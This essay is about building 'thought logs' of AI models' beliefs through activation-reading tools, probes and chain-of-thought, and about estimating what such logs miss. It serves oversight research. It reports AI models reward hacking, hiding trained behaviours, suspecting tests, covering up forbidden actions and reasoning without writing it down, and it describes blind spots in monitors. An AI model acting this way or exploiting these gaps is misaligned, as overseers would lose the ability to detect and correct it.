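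(1 − f)ⁿ

A sample of 50 tokens misses a belief visible at 5% of tokens about 8% of the time, and one visible at 1% about 61% of the time. Reducing the second figure to 5% requires reading about 300 tokens. These figures hold only if the NLA always reports the belief when it is there. If it reports the belief only half the time, a sample of 50 misses the one visible at 1% of tokens about 78% of the time.

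Sampling probably explains part of what the NLA missed in the blackmail test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read 50 tokens from responses several thousand tokens long, and Opus 4.6 stated its suspicion in only a small part of each.

Reading scattered tokens also makes confabulation harder to spot, since one can't check whether a claim is repeated nearby. Reading ten groups of five neighbouring tokens would allow this check without increasing the number of tokens read. But if a belief shows up in only one stretch of 100 tokens in a 10,000-token conversation, ten groups will miss it about 90% of the time.

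A better compromise may be to run a method that takes little compute, such as the J-lens, on every token and use the NLA only where something looks unusual. If "fake" appeared in the J-lens output, a program could request full NLA descriptions of the surrounding tokens. But the log would miss whatever the first method misses. For example, when Sonnet 4.5 was keeping track of the length of its lines, nothing in the J-lens output would have triggered the NLA.

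### Written reasoning as a ready-made log

Many language models write out their reasoning before giving an answer, which is called chain of thought. This text has much of what a thought log needs. Its sentences are in order, and they often express goals ("I need to find the bug") and degrees of confidence ("this is probably the cause"), the fields that are hardest to fill by other methods. The model reads each step before writing the next, so earlier steps can influence later ones. Producing the text takes no extra work, since the model writes it anyway. Chalmers says that in the best case it could serve as a sort of thought log.

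Chalmers also sees serious limitations. The most important is that written reasoning is often *unfaithful*, meaning it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. He cites 2023 work by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who found that models often gave false reasons for their answers. This isn't too surprising, because when training rewards a model for a correct final answer, the steps only have to help it get there, and they can do that without describing everything that influenced the answer.

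Written reasoning is also incomplete. For example, a reward led Opus 4.6 to give even numbers instead of odd ones, but the reward never appeared in its written reasoning. Someone reading only the text would have seen a strange, unexplained mistake.

The method works only for systems that reason in writing. If a model answers immediately and we then ask it to explain itself, the explanation played no part in producing the answer. The same applies when we ask a model afterwards whether it thought it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer NLA descriptions to asking the model. When asked, the model may put together clues that it hadn't combined at the time, and so report a suspicion that it formed only then. Asking also relies on the model to answer honestly. An NLA works from a single activation, which gives it less material for new inferences, though its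 descriptions can still contain made-up details.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that written reasoning is becoming less complete as models improve. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, concludes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

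One of these properties is the need to write things down. Without writing any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models tested could solve only problems that would take about 6, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the models took.

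Anthropic has seen the same trend in its own models. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

A student's solution to a 40-minute problem might fill a page with intermediate results. If a model needs similar results but writes none of them, they have to be in its activations, and a log would have to record them from there. Several might be at the same token in different layers, which is where sampling a few tokens at one layer works worst. Written reasoning should remain most informative about problems that a model can't solve without it, but as models improve, fewer of the problems people give them will be of that kind.

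### What runs today

The interpretability company Goodfire has developed probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing what its developers wanted, for example by copying the answers to a test. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes tests on three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and three common benchmarks for AI agents. The models hacked the reward in 50% to 96% of their attempts, depending on the model and benchmark.

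To find a signal for this behaviour, the researchers took the difference between average activations on simple, artificial coding examples, much as Marks and Tegmark had done for truth. They then looked for internet texts on which the signal was strong. One described computers designed to be fast only during speed tests, and another described an image-processing system that hid information in an almost invisible pattern for later use. Probes based on this work detected reward hacking that a language model reading the written reasoning had missed, and also worked on data quite unlike their training examples.

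Linear probes are appealing largely because they take little enough compute to run on every token as the model works. Goodfire mentions a recent Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts. If each were only 2,000 tokens long, describing every token with an NLA would mean generating about 481 trillion tokens, and even 50 descriptions per transcript would take about 12 trillion. Having a second language model judge each transcript would take less compute, but Goodfire still calls it slow and prohibitively expensive.

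Such a probe would fill in one line of a thought log. In the internet texts, the signal also responds to cheating by others. A high reading is therefore good evidence that the concept of cheating is active, but logging "believes that it is cheating" requires more evidence.

Anthropic also uses methods that turn activations into text. According to Lindsey, the company builds on these methods to monitor its models in production, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That seems fair, given how often the NLA for Opus 4.6 got checkable details wrong. A monitor that often picks up the right theme can still be useful, because a person or another program can check its warnings before acting on them, but an entry in a permanent record has to get the details right too.

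### From complete accounts to narrower questions

These monitors target particular problems, as the largest interpretability teams now mostly do. Anthropic's team used to aim for a full understanding of its models by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year it has moved towards research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

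Lindsey argues that if models do more of their thinking without writing it down, methods that read activations become more urgent, because people who read only the models' text will miss more problems. Lindsey also notes that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to find out quickly what a model was "thinking" when it did such things, but a complete account of its mechanisms has proved difficult to produce.

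Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving specific safety problems, with experiments to measure progress. Henry quotes one of its reasons, that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning. In a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Neel Nanda, said he had been influenced by Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's suspicion that it was being tested. That work addressed a narrow question about a current model, and the answer affected how people should interpret the model's safety tests.

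The change makes sense for laboratories that have to decide whether to release a model next month. But narrow questions bring back the problem of open-endedness, because someone has to think of them first. Goodfire's probes would not have detected a model's belief that an English-speaking user was really Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their own audits usually begin with only vague ideas about why a model did something, and they find it hard to imagine what question would have led them to that belief. They also think an unprompted reading is stronger evidence, because an activation oracle asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" can guess that it does.

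A developer can combine the two approaches by running low-compute probes on every conversation and open-ended methods on the few that look strange. This would have worked for the Russian user, because a reply in Russian to an English prompt is easy to notice. A false belief that never led to odd behaviour or triggered a probe would be missing from the record.

### Privacy

A log of a model's beliefs would include its beliefs about its users. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions can include traits such as a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer them from the text. A log could therefore contain guesses about someone's health, politics or nationality that the person never stated. Some would be false, either because the model guessed wrong or because the reading method produced a guess the model never made. Deleting the conversation would not remove these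 guesses unless the log was deleted too.

Chalmers compares logging an AI system while someone is using it to monitoring private conversations or journals. He says logging a person's own thoughts without consent would violate their right to privacy. The procedure described here makes the privacy concern stronger because it merges entries and stores them in searchable form. Sampling and flagging would limit how much it keeps, and a developer could also remove entries about users that have no bearing on safety. Someone would have to decide which entries those are, and might have wrongly judged the belief about the Russian user irrelevant to safety.

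Chalmers also asks whether the system itself could have a right to privacy. Few people think current systems do, because the standard view is that they aren't conscious and don't matter morally for their own sake. He thinks it entirely possible that AI systems will eventually be conscious and able to reason and reflect as fully as people can. Such systems might have rights much like ours, including a right to privacy that a running record of their thoughts could violate. Developers would then have to weigh the system's privacy against the harm to people that the record might prevent, and Chalmers expects the right balance to be hard to find.

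## Measuring what the record misses

A thought log can contain thousands of entries and still leave out the one an overseer needs. Two numbers describe its quality:

accuracy = (entries that match a belief the network has) / (all entries)

recall = (beliefs the method reports) / (all beliefs the network has)

Researchers can estimate the log's accuracy by testing a sample of its entries. If the log lists a belief that the user is Russian, they can edit the activation and see whether the model stops replying in Russian. Recall is harder to measure because nobody knows how many beliefs the network has. Researchers can't test a missing entry, and a log that omits a belief looks the same as the log of a network that never had it.

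### Planting a belief and looking for it

One way to test a method against a known answer is to train a belief into a network and see whether the method finds it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits supposed errors in the system scoring its answers. Its makers had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 preferences such scoring systems supposedly share. They then trained it to act on 47 of them and to hide this. An AI agent investigated the model and succeeded if its report showed that the model knew its odd habits exploited known scoring errors.

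Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. Even with an NLA, about six in seven investigations missed a belief that was driving dozens of habits. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of habits the agents found. It mostly helped them connect a habit they had already noticed to its cause.

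The NLA began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned from the documents. Some of its mentions of scoring errors may have come from those weights rather than from the activation it was describing. This hardly matters for a list of stored beliefs, but a log of active beliefs could include a belief the model wasn't using at the time.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained the models that researchers later used to test activation oracles. Each model hid a secret word, a coded instruction or the user's gender. In their experiments, a smaller model had to guess the secret from a conversation, with or without readings from the logit lens or a sparse autoencoder. In ordinary conversations, the readings significantly improved its guesses in most settings. Readings from the original models,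 which had no secret, mostly didn't help.

When the user demanded the secret directly, the readings helped less. Researchers got much better results by writing the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and letting the model continue. This and a similar trick revealed the coded instruction and the gender over 90% of the time. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, in which case the secret isn't in the activations. A log of active beliefs should then leave it out. Researchers therefore need some evidence that the model was using a planted belief before they count it as missed.

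An active belief may still appear at only some tokens. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, for twelve models with secret words, NLA descriptions contained the word at 14% to 27% of tokens. At 14%, a random sample of ten tokens would miss the word about 22% of the time, and a sample of fifty almost never. But these models hint at their word throughout their conversations, and most beliefs probably appear at far fewer tokens.

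Planting also changes the network, so a reading method trained on the original might fail only because of that change. This seems to be a minor problem for NLAs. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reused NLAs on lightly retrained versions of four models, and reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest.

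### A suspicion with a label

A model's suspicion that it is being tested depends on the prompt, unlike a secret word, which stays the same in every conversation. To measure how often a method detects the suspicion, researchers need to know which prompts caused it. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to signal when it suspects a test. They wrote about 164,000 documents describing a fictional family of models that put the symbol "§" in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Training on these documents taught Qwen to do the same. Further training removed most talk of evaluation from its written reasoning but kept the symbol in its answers.

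The symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU exam questions, and in 0.1% when the prompt included a statement that this was not an evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before the model wrote it. They used tools built on the original Qwen, which had never learned what the symbol meant. Across four sets of prompts, the median AUROC was 0.661 for the best linear probe, 0.717 for the best J-lens reading and 0.632 for the best activation oracle reading, where chance is 0.5. On one of the four sets, none of these did clearly better than chance.

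Even these scores probably overstate how well the tools work, since each is the best of many versions. The researchers also built or asked each tool specifically to detect evaluation, whereas an open-ended log would have to include the suspicion without any prompt to look for it. A high score wouldn't always mean that a tool had read the belief. In one set, every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973.

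The symbol is also an imperfect label. In one test where the model acts as an agent, the symbol appeared in only 0.4% of answers, even when the prompt said that this was an evaluation. The model presumably understood the prompt, so a missing symbol doesn't show that the model lacked the belief, at least on tasks unlike its training.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Success also depends on how researchers plant the belief. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in some models with documents describing it and in others with conversations showing it, then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method.

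An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what the model was hiding. The agent succeeded if any guess was right, and it had 16 attempts at each model with each tool. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue, and it did not look inside the target.

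The agent's average success rate across tools was 51.3% on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, but only 22.2% on models trained on conversations and given the stronger training. Nobody knows which kind of model is more like one that has picked up a belief by accident. Tools that read activations helped with some of the easier models. For example, on one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded once in 16 attempts without extra tools and 14 times with an activation oracle. But on models with the stronger training, tools that use the model's internals made the agent slightly worse on average.

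These figures combine two kinds of failure: the record may lack the belief, or the agent reading it may miss the belief. In one case, a sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a useful clue, because the model's hidden behaviour was to cheat on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. But the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed it. A test of a thought log should therefore measure separately whether the belief is in the log and whether anyone finds it. It should also count false entries, because a log that listed every possible belief would have perfect recall. The test here allowed the agent ten guesses and did not penalise wrong ones.

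### Do planted beliefs resemble natural ones?

Results from implanted beliefs apply to natural ones only if the two are similar enough. The best evidence that they are comes from Slocum and colleagues, who found that training on documents often implants a fact deeply. In their strictest test, they implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a linear probe on 59 of the 60 facts to separate true from false, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each fact. If the probe still classified an implanted falsehood as false, the model represented that falsehood differently from ordinary knowledge.

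The probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, which were all the invented events dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five dated shortly before. Obvious falsehoods such as "gravity follows an inverse cube law" were easier to catch. One probe relied partly on signs that a text was describing a hypothetical scenario and on how normal the text seemed. The training documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, which may have left a trace in the model. Slocum and colleagues point out that such a trace doesn't show that the model disbelieves the planted fact. However, a method for reading beliefs could find a planted belief by its trace and miss a natural belief that has none.

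This has already happened in a published test. Cywiński and colleagues note that in an earlier draft they trained the secret-word and gender models on little besides the secret. This biased the models' activations towards the secret, so methods that read activations looked unrealistically good at finding the words. They fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data.

Recall on planted beliefs is not necessarily an upper limit for natural ones, because planting can make a belief either easier or harder to find. Most of these models had extra training to hide what they knew, and most of a network's ordinary beliefs have not been hidden this way. It is probably safest to plant plausible facts in several ways, mixed with plenty of unrelated text, and report the range of results.

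One can also avoid planting by using things a network has probably worked out for itself. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave Qwen3-8B blog posts, old books and essays, and asked for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The activations evidently held information Qwen couldn't otherwise report. But the correct answers are facts about the writers, which may differ from what Qwen believes about them.

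### Estimating the unseen from overlap

Planted beliefs show how well a method finds beliefs that someone chose. Comparing its list with another method's can give an estimate of how many of the network's other beliefs it misses. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in a similar way. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many of them turn up in a second catch.

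Suppose method A finds 200 beliefs, method B finds 150, and 60 are on both lists. A found 60 of B's 150, or 40%. If B's list is a fair sample of all the network's beliefs, A found about 40% of those too, so the total is 200 / 0.4 = 500. In general, with n_A and n_B for the lengths of the lists and m for the number they share, the estimated total is

N = n_A × n_B / m = 200 × 150 / 60 = 500

Statisticians call this the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. Together the lists contain 200 + 150 − 60 = 290 different beliefs, so about 210 are missing from both. With a standard correction for small samples, the 95% interval for the total is about 417 to 576, but the interval covers only chance variation.

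The formula assumes that B is no more likely to find a belief just because A found it. Real methods will often break this assumption, because some beliefs are easy for any method to find. Imagine that a network has 500 beliefs. Half are prominent, and each method finds 60% of those. The other half are faint, and each method finds 10% of those. Each list then has 175 beliefs, about 92.5 of them shared on average, and the formula gives

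175 × 175 / 92.5 ≈ 331

So the record misses about a third of the beliefs, even though each method had some chance of finding every one. The estimate leaves out any kind of belief that neither method can find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour trained into it. NLAs and activation oracles would both miss such a trigger, and comparing their lists would not reveal that it was missing.

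False entries have the opposite effect. Suppose 50 of A's 200 entries and 30 of B's 150 are false and appear on only one list. That leaves 150 and 120 genuine entries, so the estimate should have been 150 × 120 / 60 = 300. Since most of the checkable details in NLA descriptions are false, this error could easily be larger than the one from shared blind spots. Researchers would have to remove the false entries before counting.

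*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) is the closest practical test, though it concerns a different kind of log. It used the overlap between two lists to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from every log. One list combined two activity logs, and the other came from the final state of the files and records the agents had changed. The experiment replayed recorded sessions, for which the true number of actions was known, while shutting down and restarting parts of the logging system. After 23 runs with technical problems were excluded, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of the remaining 277. When the estimate used only the two activity logs, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277. The experiment had shut down the parts feeding those two logs together, so the logs often had gaps at the same time.

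The estimates can also be wrong without any visible warning. In one simulation, Theodoro made records 20% more likely to go missing for actions that left no trace in the final state. The intervals then contained the true number only 18.7% of the time, although they were barely wider than before. The estimates also depend on matching entries correctly. In a different simulation, the intervals contained the true number 94.6% of the time when every action had an exact identifier, but only 40.1% when the researcher had to match actions by what they did. Beliefs have no identifiers, so a program would have to match them by meaning.

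So it makes sense to pair methods that fail for different reasons, such as an NLA and a test of behaviour, rather than an NLA and an activation oracle that read the same layer. Even if the strong assumptions behind the estimated total are wrong, B has missed 140 beliefs that A found, and A has missed 90 that B found, provided all the entries are genuine and correctly matched.

### Beliefs that turn up only once

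Running a single method many times can also give evidence of what it misses. If nearly every belief has turned up repeatedly, there are probably few left to find, but if many have turned up only once, there are probably many more. The statisticians Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted applied this reasoning to Shakespeare's vocabulary in 1976. According to *The Statistical Compass* (2026), they concluded that his known works were consistent with him knowing at least 35,000 more words than he used in them.

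Under the Good–Turing rule, the chance that the next observation is new is about equal to the share of observations so far that occurred exactly once. If 1,000 readings of a network include 150 beliefs that appeared once, the next reading has about a 15% chance of revealing a new one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, at 95% confidence, limits the error in this estimate to about 16 percentage points with 1,000 independent readings and 1.6 points with 100,000. Neighbouring tokens in a conversation are far from independent, so a conversation log would need even more readings for the same accuracy.

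Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used a more elaborate version to estimate how many theorems and diseases language models know. They asked each model 30,000 times for 20 theorems and 3,000 times for 50 diseases, discarded answers that weren't in reference works or databases, and merged different names for the same thing. They then estimated how many more would appear in 100 times as many answers:

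unseen = h₁n₁ + h₂n₂ + … + h_k n_k

Here n₁ is the number of items that appeared once, n₂ the number that appeared twice, and so on. The weights h come from a formula that limits how much the estimate can vary.

| Model and subject | Items named | Estimated total | Share named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, theorems | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% |
| ChatGPT-3.5, theorems | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| ChatGPT-4o, theorems | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
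| Llama 3 70B, diseases | 1,777 | 7,564 | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, diseases | 763 | 763 | 100% |

ChatGPT-4o named fewer theorems than its predecessor but had a higher estimated total. If the estimates are right, a simple count would have ranked the two models in the wrong order. But the estimates are quite sensitive to how many times each item was seen. With k = 6, each item seen once adds about 5.8 to the estimate, each item seen twice subtracts about 14.3, and each item seen three times adds about 19. The estimate that Qwen had named every disease it knew is also hard to believe.

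The totals cover only what the model would eventually name in response to the same prompt. They exclude a theorem that the model names only when asked about knots, and any fact that it represents but never states. Xiang Li and colleagues also removed every answer they couldn't verify, so the totals leave out false beliefs.

A small sample of answers can miss some meanings even on a single question. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) calculates that if the possible answers have more than four meanings, and some are much more common than others, ten answers will probably miss at least one.

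### Why 70% of the variance is not 70% of the beliefs

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) measures how closely an NLA's reconstructed activation matches the original. An FVE of 0.70 doesn't mean that the NLA's description contains 70% of the beliefs in the activation, because variance measures how much the numbers differ from one activation to another, not how much they affect what the model does.

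Suppose a belief is active in a share p of activations, and that it moves each of them a distance d in a direction of its own. It then contributes

p(1 − p)d²

to the total variance. If the belief is active in 1% of activations and d is 0.5, it contributes 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.25, or about 0.0025. With a total variance of 0.5, that is half of one percent. An NLA that always left out this belief might have an FVE of 0.700 instead of 0.705, even if the belief was "I am being tested" and determined everything the model did next.

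Important beliefs may account for little variance. Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the part of a concept's representation that mattered most for what the model could report typically accounted for 6–7% of the representation's variance. If the same were true of whole activations, a description could omit that part and still reach an FVE of 0.93.

Bazzani and Mossing found that recall can fall while reconstruction improves. They tested NLAs for Qwen3-8B throughout 500 steps of reinforcement learning. Every test score rose during the first 100 steps. After that, the NLAs became worse at reporting the period of a book and the technique Qwen was using to solve a maths problem without writing out its working, though reconstruction kept improving. The researchers suggest that such information may do little to help rebuild the activation, so training replaces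 it with details that help more. Similarly, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for two smaller Claude models, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it did best on four of their five tests of whether descriptions contained known information.

A belief can also be absent from the activation the NLA reconstructs, in which case even a perfect reconstruction would miss it. Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA on layer 24, and for six of the secret words, it named the word more reliably when they gave it an activation from an earlier layer.

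An FVE below 1 means the reconstruction has lost something, which may or may not include beliefs. A more relevant check would be to put the reconstructed activation back into the model and see whether the model's output changes. If it does, the description has lost something the model was using.

### Reporting recall

A developer who reports recall should say what counted as a belief and how the researchers planted it. If a method finds 12 of 40 planted beliefs, its recall on beliefs of that kind is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 18% to 45%. Even finding all 40 wouldn't show perfect recall, since a method that misses 7% of such beliefs would find all 40 about one time in 20. The developer should also report the share of entries that are false, because a method can raise its recall by guessing more when wrong guesses carry no penalty, as with the ten guesses allowed in *AuditBench*.

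Recall should be measured separately for brief and lasting beliefs, and probably for active and stored ones, because a single figure would hide too much. To save computing time, Bazzani and Mossing also tried describing the average of many neighbouring activations instead of each one. Wider averages made it harder to recover secret words, which were most visible at the start of a reply. They also made it easier to detect that a model had invented something, until the average extended beyond the invented passage.

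These figures tell an overseer how much to conclude from an empty search. Suppose that before reading the log, she thinks there is a 20% chance that a model suspects a test. The method has a recall of 30% for this suspicion and never raises false alarms. If the log doesn't mention the suspicion, the chance falls only to

0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 0.15

With a recall of 90%, it would fall to about 0.02.
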